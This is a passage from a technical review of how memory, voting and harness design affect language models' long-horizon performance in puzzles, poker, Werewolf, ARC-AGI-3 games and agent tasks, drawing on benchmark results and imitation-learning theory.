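P(all s steps correct)    = (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)^(-s)
```

The twenty-disc puzzle has 1,048,575 moves. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance on each move that voting picks a wrong answer is about one in a billion, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 0.999. The table shows how quickly the result changes with *k*.

| Accuracy of one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
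|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | Practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The extra computation is modest compared with the gain. With 99.9% accuracy and a required lead of three votes, most moves need only three votes, and the whole puzzle needs just over three million. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

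Voting helps when the solution is divided into single moves, because one move is short enough for most attempts to agree. Voting on whole solutions would not work. At 99.9% accuracy per move, practically every twenty-disc solution would contain an error, and different attempts would go wrong in different places, so there would be no correct solution to win the vote.

The formula requires each answer to be correct more than half the time and the votes on a move to be independent. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped Gemma3-12B only slightly. The model was usually wrong when it had to add two values per turn without reasoning, so voting was unlikely to correct its errors. All its attempts at a turn also shared the same history, including any mistakes.

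#### What the million moves show

GPT-4.1-mini completed the full puzzle without an error, which shows that a language model can execute a very long procedure reliably. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution.

With one-step calls, which left earlier moves out of the prompt, the model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs increased. The original formula should therefore give a reasonable estimate of how far the model would have got without voting. At one error per thousand moves, the model would have solved ten discs about 36% of the time and eleven discs about 13% of the time. On this estimate, it needed voting to get from about ten discs to twenty.

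The experiment can't show how much the missing history helped, because Meyerson and colleagues didn't run the same system with the earlier moves in the prompt. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) comes closer by comparing three formats on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a row must swap places. The model either wrote the whole solution, wrote as many moves as it could before starting again from the latest position, or gave one move per call. In every format, it had the strategy and wrote down the position after each move.

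One move per call generally worked best, even without voting. The most likely reason is that the model had less earlier work in its context, since all three formats included the strategy and a written position. But on larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could write several moves per call.

Pushkin and Abbé also measured what voting added to one-move calls:

| Model | Pieces on each side | Moves | Solved without voting | Solved with voting |
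|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |

Neither version had any history, so the gains in the table come entirely from voting. With one more piece on each side, o4-mini's success rate fell to 16% even with voting, because on a few moves it gave the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

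## Can a player with no memory recover from a mistake?

Voting makes mistakes rarer, but it can't undo the ones that still occur. If the harness applies each move, a player without memory is given the true position after a mistake and can continue from there, but if the model writes down the next position, an error in it carries over into the prompts that follow.

### When the harness applies the moves

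Take the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, all on peg 0. The correct first move takes disc 1 to peg 2. Suppose the player moves it to peg 1 instead. The next prompt shows this position:

```
Peg 0:  3 2
Peg 1:  1
Peg 2:
```

A player that can find the best move from any position now moves disc 1 to peg 2, which leads to the position it should have reached on the first move. The solution takes eight moves instead of seven, and the player never needs to know that it made a mistake.

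Being able to recover makes a large difference in long puzzles. The formula *p*ⁿ in the previous section assumed that a player never repairs a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, a correct move brings the player one move closer to the solution. A wrong but legal move takes it at most one move further away, because the player can always move the disc back. A player who is right with probability *p* in every position therefore gets closer by at least *p* − (1 − *p*) moves per turn on average. If the shortest solution has *n* moves, then

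```
average number of moves needed  <=  n / (2p - 1)
```

With ten discs, *n* is 1,023. A player with 99% accuracy has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of solving the puzzle without an error. If it can carry on after its errors, it solves the puzzle in about 1,044 moves on average.

A real model may do worse than this. Positions off the usual route may be harder for it. If it gives the same wrong answer every time a certain position comes up, it can cycle through the same positions, as models did in Su and colleagues' test.

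Some mistakes can't be repaired at all. In Checkers Jumping, red pieces move only to the right and blue pieces only to the left. A piece can slide into the empty space or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. Pushkin and Abbé use this position as an example in their prompt:

```
R . R B B
```

The correct move is for the nearer blue piece to jump over the red one. If the red piece on the left slides into the space instead, the position becomes `. R R B B` and no piece can move. Every legal move in this puzzle either keeps to a shortest solution or makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a perfect memory would not help after a mistake.

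Chess falls between these two puzzles. A lost queen doesn't come back, but the opponent may make mistakes too. Against a random opponent, o4-mini blundered often but rarely lost.

### When the model writes down the position

Now suppose the model correctly moves disc 1 to peg 2 but reports that the disc is still on peg 1. The next prompt then shows the same position as before, which is now wrong. The best move from that position is to take disc 1 from peg 1 to peg 2, but this move is illegal because peg 1 is empty in the real puzzle.

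After an impossible second move, the model can carry on to what looks like a perfect finish. A format check won't find the error, because all three discs are present and in a legal order. Only a program that replays the moves from the start will find it. If the prompt included the previous move, that move would contradict the position, but only for one turn.

Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". They had models keep track of the position themselves to measure what models can do without tools. Success collapsed as Checkers Jumping puzzles got larger, even with one step per call, which was usually the best of their three formats.

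#### A few hard steps

The collapse came from a small number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time with twelve or more pieces on each side, as did GPT-5.2 with fifteen.

Most of o4-mini's errors were in writing the new board, not in choosing the move. When a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, the model tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. On one of o4-mini's hardest steps, with thirteen pieces on each side, all 50 answers had the correct move, but 33 had the same wrong board and 17 had the right one.

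Voting lowers accuracy on a step like this. Each answer is right 34% of the time, so the voting formula gives only a 12% chance of choosing the right board when the winner must lead by three votes. Requiring a larger lead would make the wrong board even more likely to win.

The hard steps differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a mix of models might get past them. Counting the pieces would be a simpler remedy. Meyerson and colleagues' harness rejected any position with a missing disc, and the same check would catch a missing or extra checker.

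A harness that applied the moves would prevent errors in the board altogether. In one test, o4-mini voted 32 times on each step. It did about as well when it had to choose a move and write the board as when it was given the move and only had to write the board. Keeping track of the position therefore limited its performance, and these results provide little evidence of how well it would choose moves if the harness kept the board.

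#### Looking a few steps ahead

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), keeps the model in charge of the position but checks doubtful steps. It works as follows:

1. The model gives the next step several times in separate calls. If all the answers agree, the harness accepts the step.
2. If they disagree, the model writes eight steps from the current position and, in another call, eight steps from the position before it.
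3. The answer from the earlier position has to begin with the step that the harness has already accepted. If it doesn't, the harness asks again.
4. Each of these longer answers counts as one vote on the current step. The harness repeats the calls until one version leads by three votes.

Writing further ahead can help because a wrong board may lead to a contradiction a few steps later, giving the model a chance to correct itself within the same reply. It also means a hard step doesn't always come first. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight steps right, it stayed accurate for the rest, so correct work early in a reply seems to help later steps, just as earlier errors hurt them.

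This would also explain why GPT-5.2 did better on large puzzles when it could write several steps per call. Its calls started from different positions, and some began with an easy step and reached the hard one later.

The table shows how often each method solved Checkers Jumping over repeated runs, usually 50. "Qwen" is Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

| Model | Pieces on each side | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
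|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
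| Qwen | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved puzzles with 14 or 16 pieces on each side but rarely or never solved those with 13, 15 or 17. A constant error rate could not produce this pattern, because it would make success fall with every extra piece. LEAD did better than voting in most cases, though not for Qwen with 14 pieces.

LEAD also uses more tokens than voting. With 13 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 used about 5.2 million tokens per solution, compared with 1 million for voting. With 17 pieces, it used about 43.5 million, compared with 2.1 million.

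LEAD catches errors before the harness accepts them, but it cannot repair them afterwards. Once the harness has accepted a wrong step, it rejects any longer answer that conflicts with that step.

### What a record of mistakes can offer

After a mistake, a record of the game can show which moves the player has already tried, which moves were illegal and which plans have failed. A perfect player could work all this out again from the position, but an imperfect player might not.

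Suppose a chess position offers a tempting sacrifice that fails to one clever defence, and a model finds the defence 80% of the time. If the sacrifice stays available for five turns and the model starts afresh on each one, it has a 67% chance of playing the sacrifice at some point. If it kept its earlier reasoning, it would only have to find the defence once.

There is some evidence of this effect outside games. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. When an agent's history grew too long, a summary replaced it. The agent could still look up anything it had seen before, because the apps kept their own data, much as a game harness keeps the position.

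The researchers restored tasks at 590 points and, from each point, let the agent continue with either the original record of its recent actions or the summary. With the summary, the agent's next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to run into an error, and its next few actions repeated more of its earlier ones. Min and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries left out information or the agents failed to use it. Still, being able to look up the current state did not fully replace a record of recent actions.

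#### Retries as a form of memory

When the harness rejects an illegal move, it can repeat the prompt with the rejected move and the reason added, which gives even a memoryless player information it lacked on its first attempt. If the harness repeats the prompt unchanged, the model has no new information and can give a different answer only by chance.

Retrying with the same prompt helps more when errors are spread randomly across attempts than when they recur in the same positions. In ChessArena's move-selection task, GPT-4.1 gave a legal move in 71.6% of positions when the prompt did not list the legal moves. If it had a 71.6% chance of giving a legal move on every attempt, it would fail six times in a row in only about one in 1,900 positions. But if it always failed in the same 28.4% of positions, retrying with the same prompt would never help. An error message is most useful in the second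 case, because it rules out the answer the model just gave.

The model loses this memory once it makes a legal move. Suppose a knight is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king to attack. The model may try to move the knight, read that the move is illegal, and choose another. On its next turn the knight is still pinned, and the model may try to move it again.

Retries also reveal nothing about moves that are legal but bad. The harness accepts a blunder in the same way as a good move.

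### When the history keeps a mistake alive

A record can also hold a player back. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in one message and in pieces. One task, about a snowball fight, became five messages:

- How long before Jay is ready?
- He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
- He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60.
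- Two melt every 15 minutes.

The answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of twelve an hour. A model that answers before the last message is likely to say three hours and then have to change its answer.

Scores on six kinds of task were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on those answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same trouble.

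The researchers also tried repeating the information, which gives the closest parallel to a game. The table shows scores on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One message with everything in a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces, then a final message with everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Pieces, with all earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Pieces only | 59.1 | 50.4 |

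In the first two rows, the model's last message contains the same complete information, but in the second row the prompt also includes the earlier conversation. That conversation lowered the scores by 14 and 18 points, even though the models had several extra chances to answer. Memoryless play is most like the first row, and a game harness that shows the full position along with the history is most like the second.

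The harm seems to depend on whether new information makes an earlier answer wrong. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when it received a document to translate two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. New sentences didn't make its earlier translations wrong. In a game, an earlier plan may no longer fit the new position, although an earlier move isn't an answer to that position.

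#### Later results

Newer models still have this problem, though less in some tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested conversations in which the user added details, changed them or moved on to a related task. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 scored 80.5% on school maths problems, against 99.0% when it got the final problem alone. On 50 software tasks, its score fell only from 86% to 80%, and DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 76%.

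Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. When a second program rewrote users' messages as explicit instructions, the models' performance fell much less. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model with its own answers to complete requests as a guide can largely close the gap for incomplete ones.

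If incomplete requests cause most of the problem, the problem should be smaller in games, because a harness can give the complete position every time. But incomplete requests can't fully explain the 14 and 18 points that models lost when the final message contained all the information.

### Editing the record of a mistake

Research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of editing the record of a mistake, using agents with software tools rather than games.

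In the first experiment, an agent had to look up values with tools and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. The researchers took 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from the same grid, with four versions of the history. The researchers measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that had the right value at the end.

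| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The falsified history did harm even though the model could have copied the correct value from it. One possible reason is that it made the square look finished. In the Hanoi example where the model reports a false position, the prompt likewise looks fine but does not match the real puzzle.

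The truthful note both identified the mistake and gave the correct value, so the gain from it doesn't measure the benefit of remembering a mistake alone. About three-quarters of the gain came from the square the note named. In a separate run, a note with only the correct value produced most of the gain, while a note that pointed out the error without correcting it made no clear difference. The chess equivalent of the truthful note would be a coach who names both the bad move and a better one, which an ordinary move history doesn't do. Every version of the experiment included some history, so it can't show how a player with no memory would have done.

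A second experiment, in AppWorld, changed the record and the world separately. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the message that the change had succeeded or replaced it with an error message, and either kept the change itself or undid it. The table shows how often the same two models then completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change undone | Change kept |
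|---|---|---|
| "Succeeded" | 28% | 49% |
| "Failed" | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better with the true message. In six of the eight models that the researchers eventually tested, the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database. In tasks where the change had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false "failed" message, compared with 4% after a true "succeeded" message.

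An AppWorld agent has to query the apps to check whether its history is true. A game harness that shows the true position before every move makes that check much easier, and a player with no memory has no history that could contradict the position.

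## What does memory add when information is hidden or the rules are unknown?

A harness for chess or the Tower of Hanoi can make up for missing history by showing the full position, but a poker harness can't show everyone's cards without ruining the game. Each poker player sees only part of the position, so the same view can fit many different positions. In partially observable games like this, earlier observations can contain useful information that is missing from the current one.

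### When different positions look the same

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the state changes as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but the player sees only an observation *o*, which has probability *O(o | s)* in state *s*. The Markov property holds for the states but not, in general, for the observations.

A small game, based on an example that Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published in 1994, shows how much this can lower a player's score. Two rooms look identical, and each has a left and a right button. In room A, the left button earns a point and takes the player to room B. In room B, the right button earns a point and takes the player back to room A. Pressing the wrong button loses a point and leaves the player in the same room. The table shows the results over 100 turns, starting in room A.

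| Player | Total points |
|---|---|
| Always presses left | −98 |
| Always presses right | −100 |
| Chooses at random | 0 on average |
| Alternates, starting with left | 100 |

To alternate, the player has to remember which button it pressed last. Without memory, it does best to choose at random. If it presses left with probability *p*, it spends a share 1 − *p* of its turns in room A in the long run, and its average score per turn is

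```
(1-p)(2p-1) + p(1-2p) = -(2p-1)^2
```

This is at most zero, and equals zero only when *p* is one half. Random choice stops the player from getting stuck in one room, but memory adds another point per turn. By contrast, a player that sees the full state never needs to choose at random to do as well as possible. Michael Littman showed, also in 1994, that finding even the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

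Memory doesn't have to mean a full transcript. A player can instead keep a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything that has happened. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief *b′* is

```
b'(s') is proportional to O(o | s') * (sum over s of P(s' | s, a) * b(s))
```

The belief contains everything useful in the history, so it can replace the position. In the two-room game, it is the name of the current room. In Texas Hold'em it is much larger, since one opponent can hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards before the shared cards appear.

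### Facts that the player can't look up again

In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested what happens when a harness drops a fact that a model will need. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna saw the fact, worked through routine steps, and then had to pick the matching option out of ten. With the full history in the prompt, it was right in all 200 tasks. When the harness kept only the most recent turns, it was right in 7.5% of tasks, about the same as guessing. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and scored 100%, even with the shortened history.

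Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, except that it chose no option when it had lost the fact. The low scores were expected because the harness had removed the answer. The same cut did not reduce success when the model could recover the fact, which is the useful result.

Notes helped only a little. When the harness gave gpt-6-luna the option to write notes for later use, its score rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the needed fact in only 21.5% of tasks, but the model used it in all of those. A model that takes notes has to predict what will matter later. With both summaries and notes, gpt-6-luna succeeded in 92% of tasks where it had worked out the fact from clues, but in only 43% of those where it had seen the fact directly.

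### Hidden cards and roles

In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets another chip. The first player must have the jack or the king. In one well-known optimal strategy, the first player always bets with the king and bluffs with a third of jacks, so a bet means the king three times out of four. The second player can pay one chip to win three:

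```
1/4 * 3  -  3/4 * 1  =  0
```

Calling and folding are therefore equally good on average, so a test of isolated positions has no single best move to mark as correct. The choice still matters over many hands, because if the second player always folded queens, bluffing would always be profitable. Calling with exactly a third of them makes the bluff break even. Random choice, which kept the player from getting stuck in the two rooms, here keeps the player from becoming predictable. A model that gives the same answer every time it holds a queen will lose chips to an opponent who notices.

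The size of the pot reveals the bet in Kuhn poker, but in larger games different bets can produce the same pot. A raise before the shared cards appear also suggests a different hand than a raise afterward. This is why the Texas Hold'em prompts in BotzoneBench include the players' public actions. Without those actions, a single-move prompt can still test whether a model judges the strength of its own hand and works out the price of a call. Repeating the prompt many times can also show how often the model bluffs.

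Werewolf depends on history even more. Players talk and vote to eliminate hidden werewolves, who know one another. Suppose six players remain, one of them a werewolf. A villager without memory can only give each of the other five a 20% chance. Now suppose one of them earlier defended a player who turned out to be a werewolf, and that werewolves do this 60% of the time and villagers 20%. The chance that this player is the werewolf rises to

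```
(0.2 * 0.6) / (0.2 * 0.6 + 0.8 * 0.2) = 43%
```

In Werewolf, a prompt without the earlier conversation can test whether a model casts a valid vote and argues persuasively, but not whether a villager notices that someone has changed their story. It works somewhat better for testing werewolves because they already know the roles, but they still can't tell who suspects them.

### Opponents with habits

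A game can also hide how the opponent chooses its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent might always play whatever would have beaten the player's last move. A player who always chooses rock then loses every round after the first, and one who chooses at random breaks even on average. A player who remembers their last move can win every round after the first.

Most habits are harder to spot. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, always playing paper gains a quarter of a point per round. But it takes about 50 rounds on average before the record favours this habit over purely random play by twenty to one. A window of the last ten moves, like ChessArena's, is too short to reveal a habit this weak.

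A single-move prompt can describe an opponent's habit and test whether the model picks the best reply to it. It can't test whether the model would have noticed the habit, or would realise that the opponent had changed tactics. Missing such a change is the main risk of relying on a record of past play.

### Memory in games that hide almost nothing

Memory can change scores even when the player can see the whole position, so comparing scores with and without it doesn't necessarily measure the effect of hidden information. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested a memory module on two such fully visible games: 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to merge equal ones, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The module adds recent positions and moves to the prompt, along with lessons that OpenAI's o3 writes about the play so far. The table shows average scores over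 three runs, with the board given as text.

| Model | 2048, no memory | 2048, memory | Sokoban, no memory | Sokoban, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 117.0 | 120.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 117.4 | 117.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 115.3 | 113.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 106.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 | 108.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 106.7 | 0 | 0 |

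The three reasoning models gained little or nothing from memory in the game 2048. The other three gained a lot, but memory mostly lifted them from well below the score of random play (100.4) to slightly above it. Without memory, they may have kept choosing moves that left the board unchanged, which a record of recent moves would help them avoid. The lessons may also have helped simply because a stronger model wrote them.

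In the benchmark's other four games, the researchers only compared results with and without the whole harness, which also converted images into text. With the harness, o3's score rose from 106 to 647 in Candy Crush, from 31 to 42 in Tetris, from 1,955 to 3,445 in Super Mario Bros and from 8 to 16 in Ace Attorney, each in a single run. Memory should matter most in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with clues spread over hundreds of lines of dialogue, but it isn't possible to tell from these scores how much of the gain came from memory.

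### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, doesn't tell players the rules. At each step, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An unknown rule works like a hidden part of the state because the player has to infer it from the effects of earlier actions.

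In the game LS20, for example, the player walks to a goal that opens only when a "key" in the corner of the screen matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles change the key. A single picture of the board doesn't show what each tile does, so the player has to step on one and compare the key before and after.

A single-move prompt without history could test whether a model can pick out the important objects and choose an informative first experiment, but it can't test whether the model learns from the result, because the next prompt wouldn't show the earlier board.

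Forgetting also lowers the score of a player who eventually succeeds, because the player repeats old experiments. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took and squares the result. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for that level.

#### The two official setups

ARC Prize runs models in two setups, and both keep some memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

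| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists the 100%, dated November 17, 2026. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. It doesn't say how much of the gap comes from preserved reasoning, compaction or anything else.

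Preserved reasoning doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra should have had little reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI does credit memory for an earlier model's improvement. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while writing only a sixth as much, when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 42 boards of 4,096 cells each.

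OpenAI was testing its own model and changed both settings at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

#### Changing one part at a time

Lencevicius tried to separate the effects by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games with four versions of the harness.

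| Harness | Older turns | Invited to take notes | Earlier reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summaries and notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries only | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed most of the gap, even without the model's earlier reasoning. But each average comes from one run of each game, and two runs of the same game with the first harness scored 18 and 58. The score for summaries only would have been 49.7 if Lencevicius had counted an earlier run of one game instead of its replacement. A 40-point swing in one game moves the average by only 10, so chance is less likely to explain the 54-point gain from summaries than to explain the smaller changes. Lencevicius also chose games with a large known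 gap between the two official setups, so the gain may be smaller in other games.

### A complete record beside the conversation

A harness can also keep the whole game in a file and let the model search it. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a log of every action and the resulting board. Over five runs of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

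The log helped most when the board didn't reveal how the game worked. In a maze game called m0r0, where each action affects two blocks, the agent scored 100% in every run with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It used the log to build a simulation of the game, then searched for routes of more than 50 moves. In two other games, sb26 and cd82, the board largely showed how the puzzle worked, and the agent did well with or without the log.

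Lencevicius's four games included these two, on which Gemini scored 5 and 7 with the near-Standard harness but 100 and 73 with the Provider Adapter. The two studies used different models, but they also differed in how much memory the agent had. Even without the log, Fox and colleagues' agent still had considerable memory, because it kept a long conversation and could save notes and code in files.

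The agent also needed good tools to use the log. When it could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the fully equipped agent without a log. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%.

Fox and colleagues used NetHack, a dungeon game with a hidden map and permanent death, to test memory across games. The agent played five games in a row with the same random seed. The log made a modest difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

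#### What one model did with its record

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a smaller model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in a harness that keeps two kinds of memory. One is a record of every action and board. The other is the conversation, which contains the model's reasoning and code, and the harness cuts it in half when it reaches about 118,000 tokens. At each turn the model sees images of the current board and the cells that have changed, and it can use Python to look up anything in the record.

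The record didn't preserve the model's conclusions. The researchers used other AI models to diagnose 109 plays that had stopped before completing a level. They blamed the harness for eight. In six of those, the harness had cut the conversation and the model had lost a rule it had already worked out. The boards that had led it to the rule were still in the record, but it would have had to work out the rule again.

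The model also missed evidence that was in the record all along. In the game VC33, it made seven clicks in one turn. The fourth turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again, so neither image in the next prompt showed the orange bar. The model didn't mention orange until 32 actions later, and it lost the level.

Aioanei and colleagues repeatedly let the model continue from the point just after those clicks. It completed the level in 9 of 20 attempts without help and in 17 of 20 when the harness sent it a message about the orange bar and where to find it in the record. Similar messages made no overall difference in three other games, where the model completed 14 of 30 attempts both with and without them.

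Starting from four points in failed games, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 new attempts with no help. If researchers had added memory to one of these games and tried once, the memory would have seemed to work about half the time even if it did nothing.

More information in the prompt could also hurt performance. In a matched comparison, the model completed 41 levels when the harness added a computed summary of the game to every turn, and 45 when it didn't. The summaries took up space in the conversation, so the harness had to shorten the conversation 20 times instead of 13.

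The model rarely used the record to test its ideas. In 100 plays it wrote 9,170 different programs, of which 145 predicted the next board or state and only six compared those predictions with what happened. Aioanei and colleagues then trained a version to make such checks. It checked 82% of its proposed rules against the record, up from 18%, but completed only 55 levels in 30 new games, compared with 141 for the original model. Its replies were more than three times as long, and both versions had the same time limit.

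## Do single-move scores predict results over whole games?

The evidence so far suggests that single-move scores and whole-game results rank models in roughly the same order. But the size of the gap between two models on single moves poorly predicts the size of the gap over whole games. If single-move scores did predict whole-game results, researchers could skip the games, which require many more model calls. A model may need a hundred calls to play one chess game, while an isolated-position test needs one call per position.

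### Why the scores can differ

The positions in a test usually come from other players' games. Liu and colleagues took theirs from games between language models, while most chess puzzles come from games between people. In a full game, a model faces the positions that its own moves lead to. If it tends to bring its queen out too early, it will repeatedly have to rescue an exposed queen, even if such positions are rare in the test.

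Average accuracy also gives every move equal weight. A player that finds the best move on 39 of 40 turns but gives away its queen on the other has an accuracy of 97.5% and probably loses. A player that never finds the best move has an accuracy of zero, but it still has a reasonable chance after 40 moves if each one lowers its chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

Ruoss and colleagues found that models with similar average accuracy can differ more on critical moves. They compared small versions of their chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations in different ways. One version, which learned to score every legal move, chose Stockfish's top move in 63.0% of ordinary positions. Another, which learned only to copy Stockfish's choice, did so in 56.7%. On puzzles, which depend on one critical idea, the gap grew from 6 points to 18 (83.3% against 65.7%). Part of the increase arises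 because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the sequence is right.

A single illegal move can also lose the whole game. OpenAI's o3 gave a legal move in 98.0% of Liu and colleagues' test positions when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. If it had the same chance on every turn and no retries, it would make 40 legal moves in a row only 45% of the time. Retries and lists of legal moves make forfeits rarer but don't eliminate them. In the LLM CHESS games of Kolasani and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was never checkmated by its opponent, which moved at random, but it lost 18 of its 30 games because it failed to follow the protocol. A few of the models that Liu and colleagues tested played worse than a random mover, mostly for the same reason.

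### How errors can grow with the length of a game

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, has a similar problem. The program learns from positions that the expert reached, but then has to act in positions that it reaches itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much this can cost. If the program disagrees with the expert in a share *e* of the expert's positions, then over *T* steps

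```
program's total cost  <=  expert's total cost + e * T^2
```

The square arises if the program's first disagreement puts it in unfamiliar positions, where it does everything wrong until the end. In the worst case, all its disagreements come at the first step. An average disagreement rate of *e* over *T* steps then means a chance of *eT* of going wrong at the first step, and each run that does so contains up to *T* mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is up to *eT*². If the disagreements are spread evenly over the steps, the expected number is about half as large.

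Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions:

- The error rate *e* comes from positions that the expert reaches, not from the program's own.
- Each step costs between 0 and 1.
- Any move that differs from the expert's counts as an error, even if it is just as good.

The bound holds however badly the program does after it leaves the expert's path. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to recover from mistakes.

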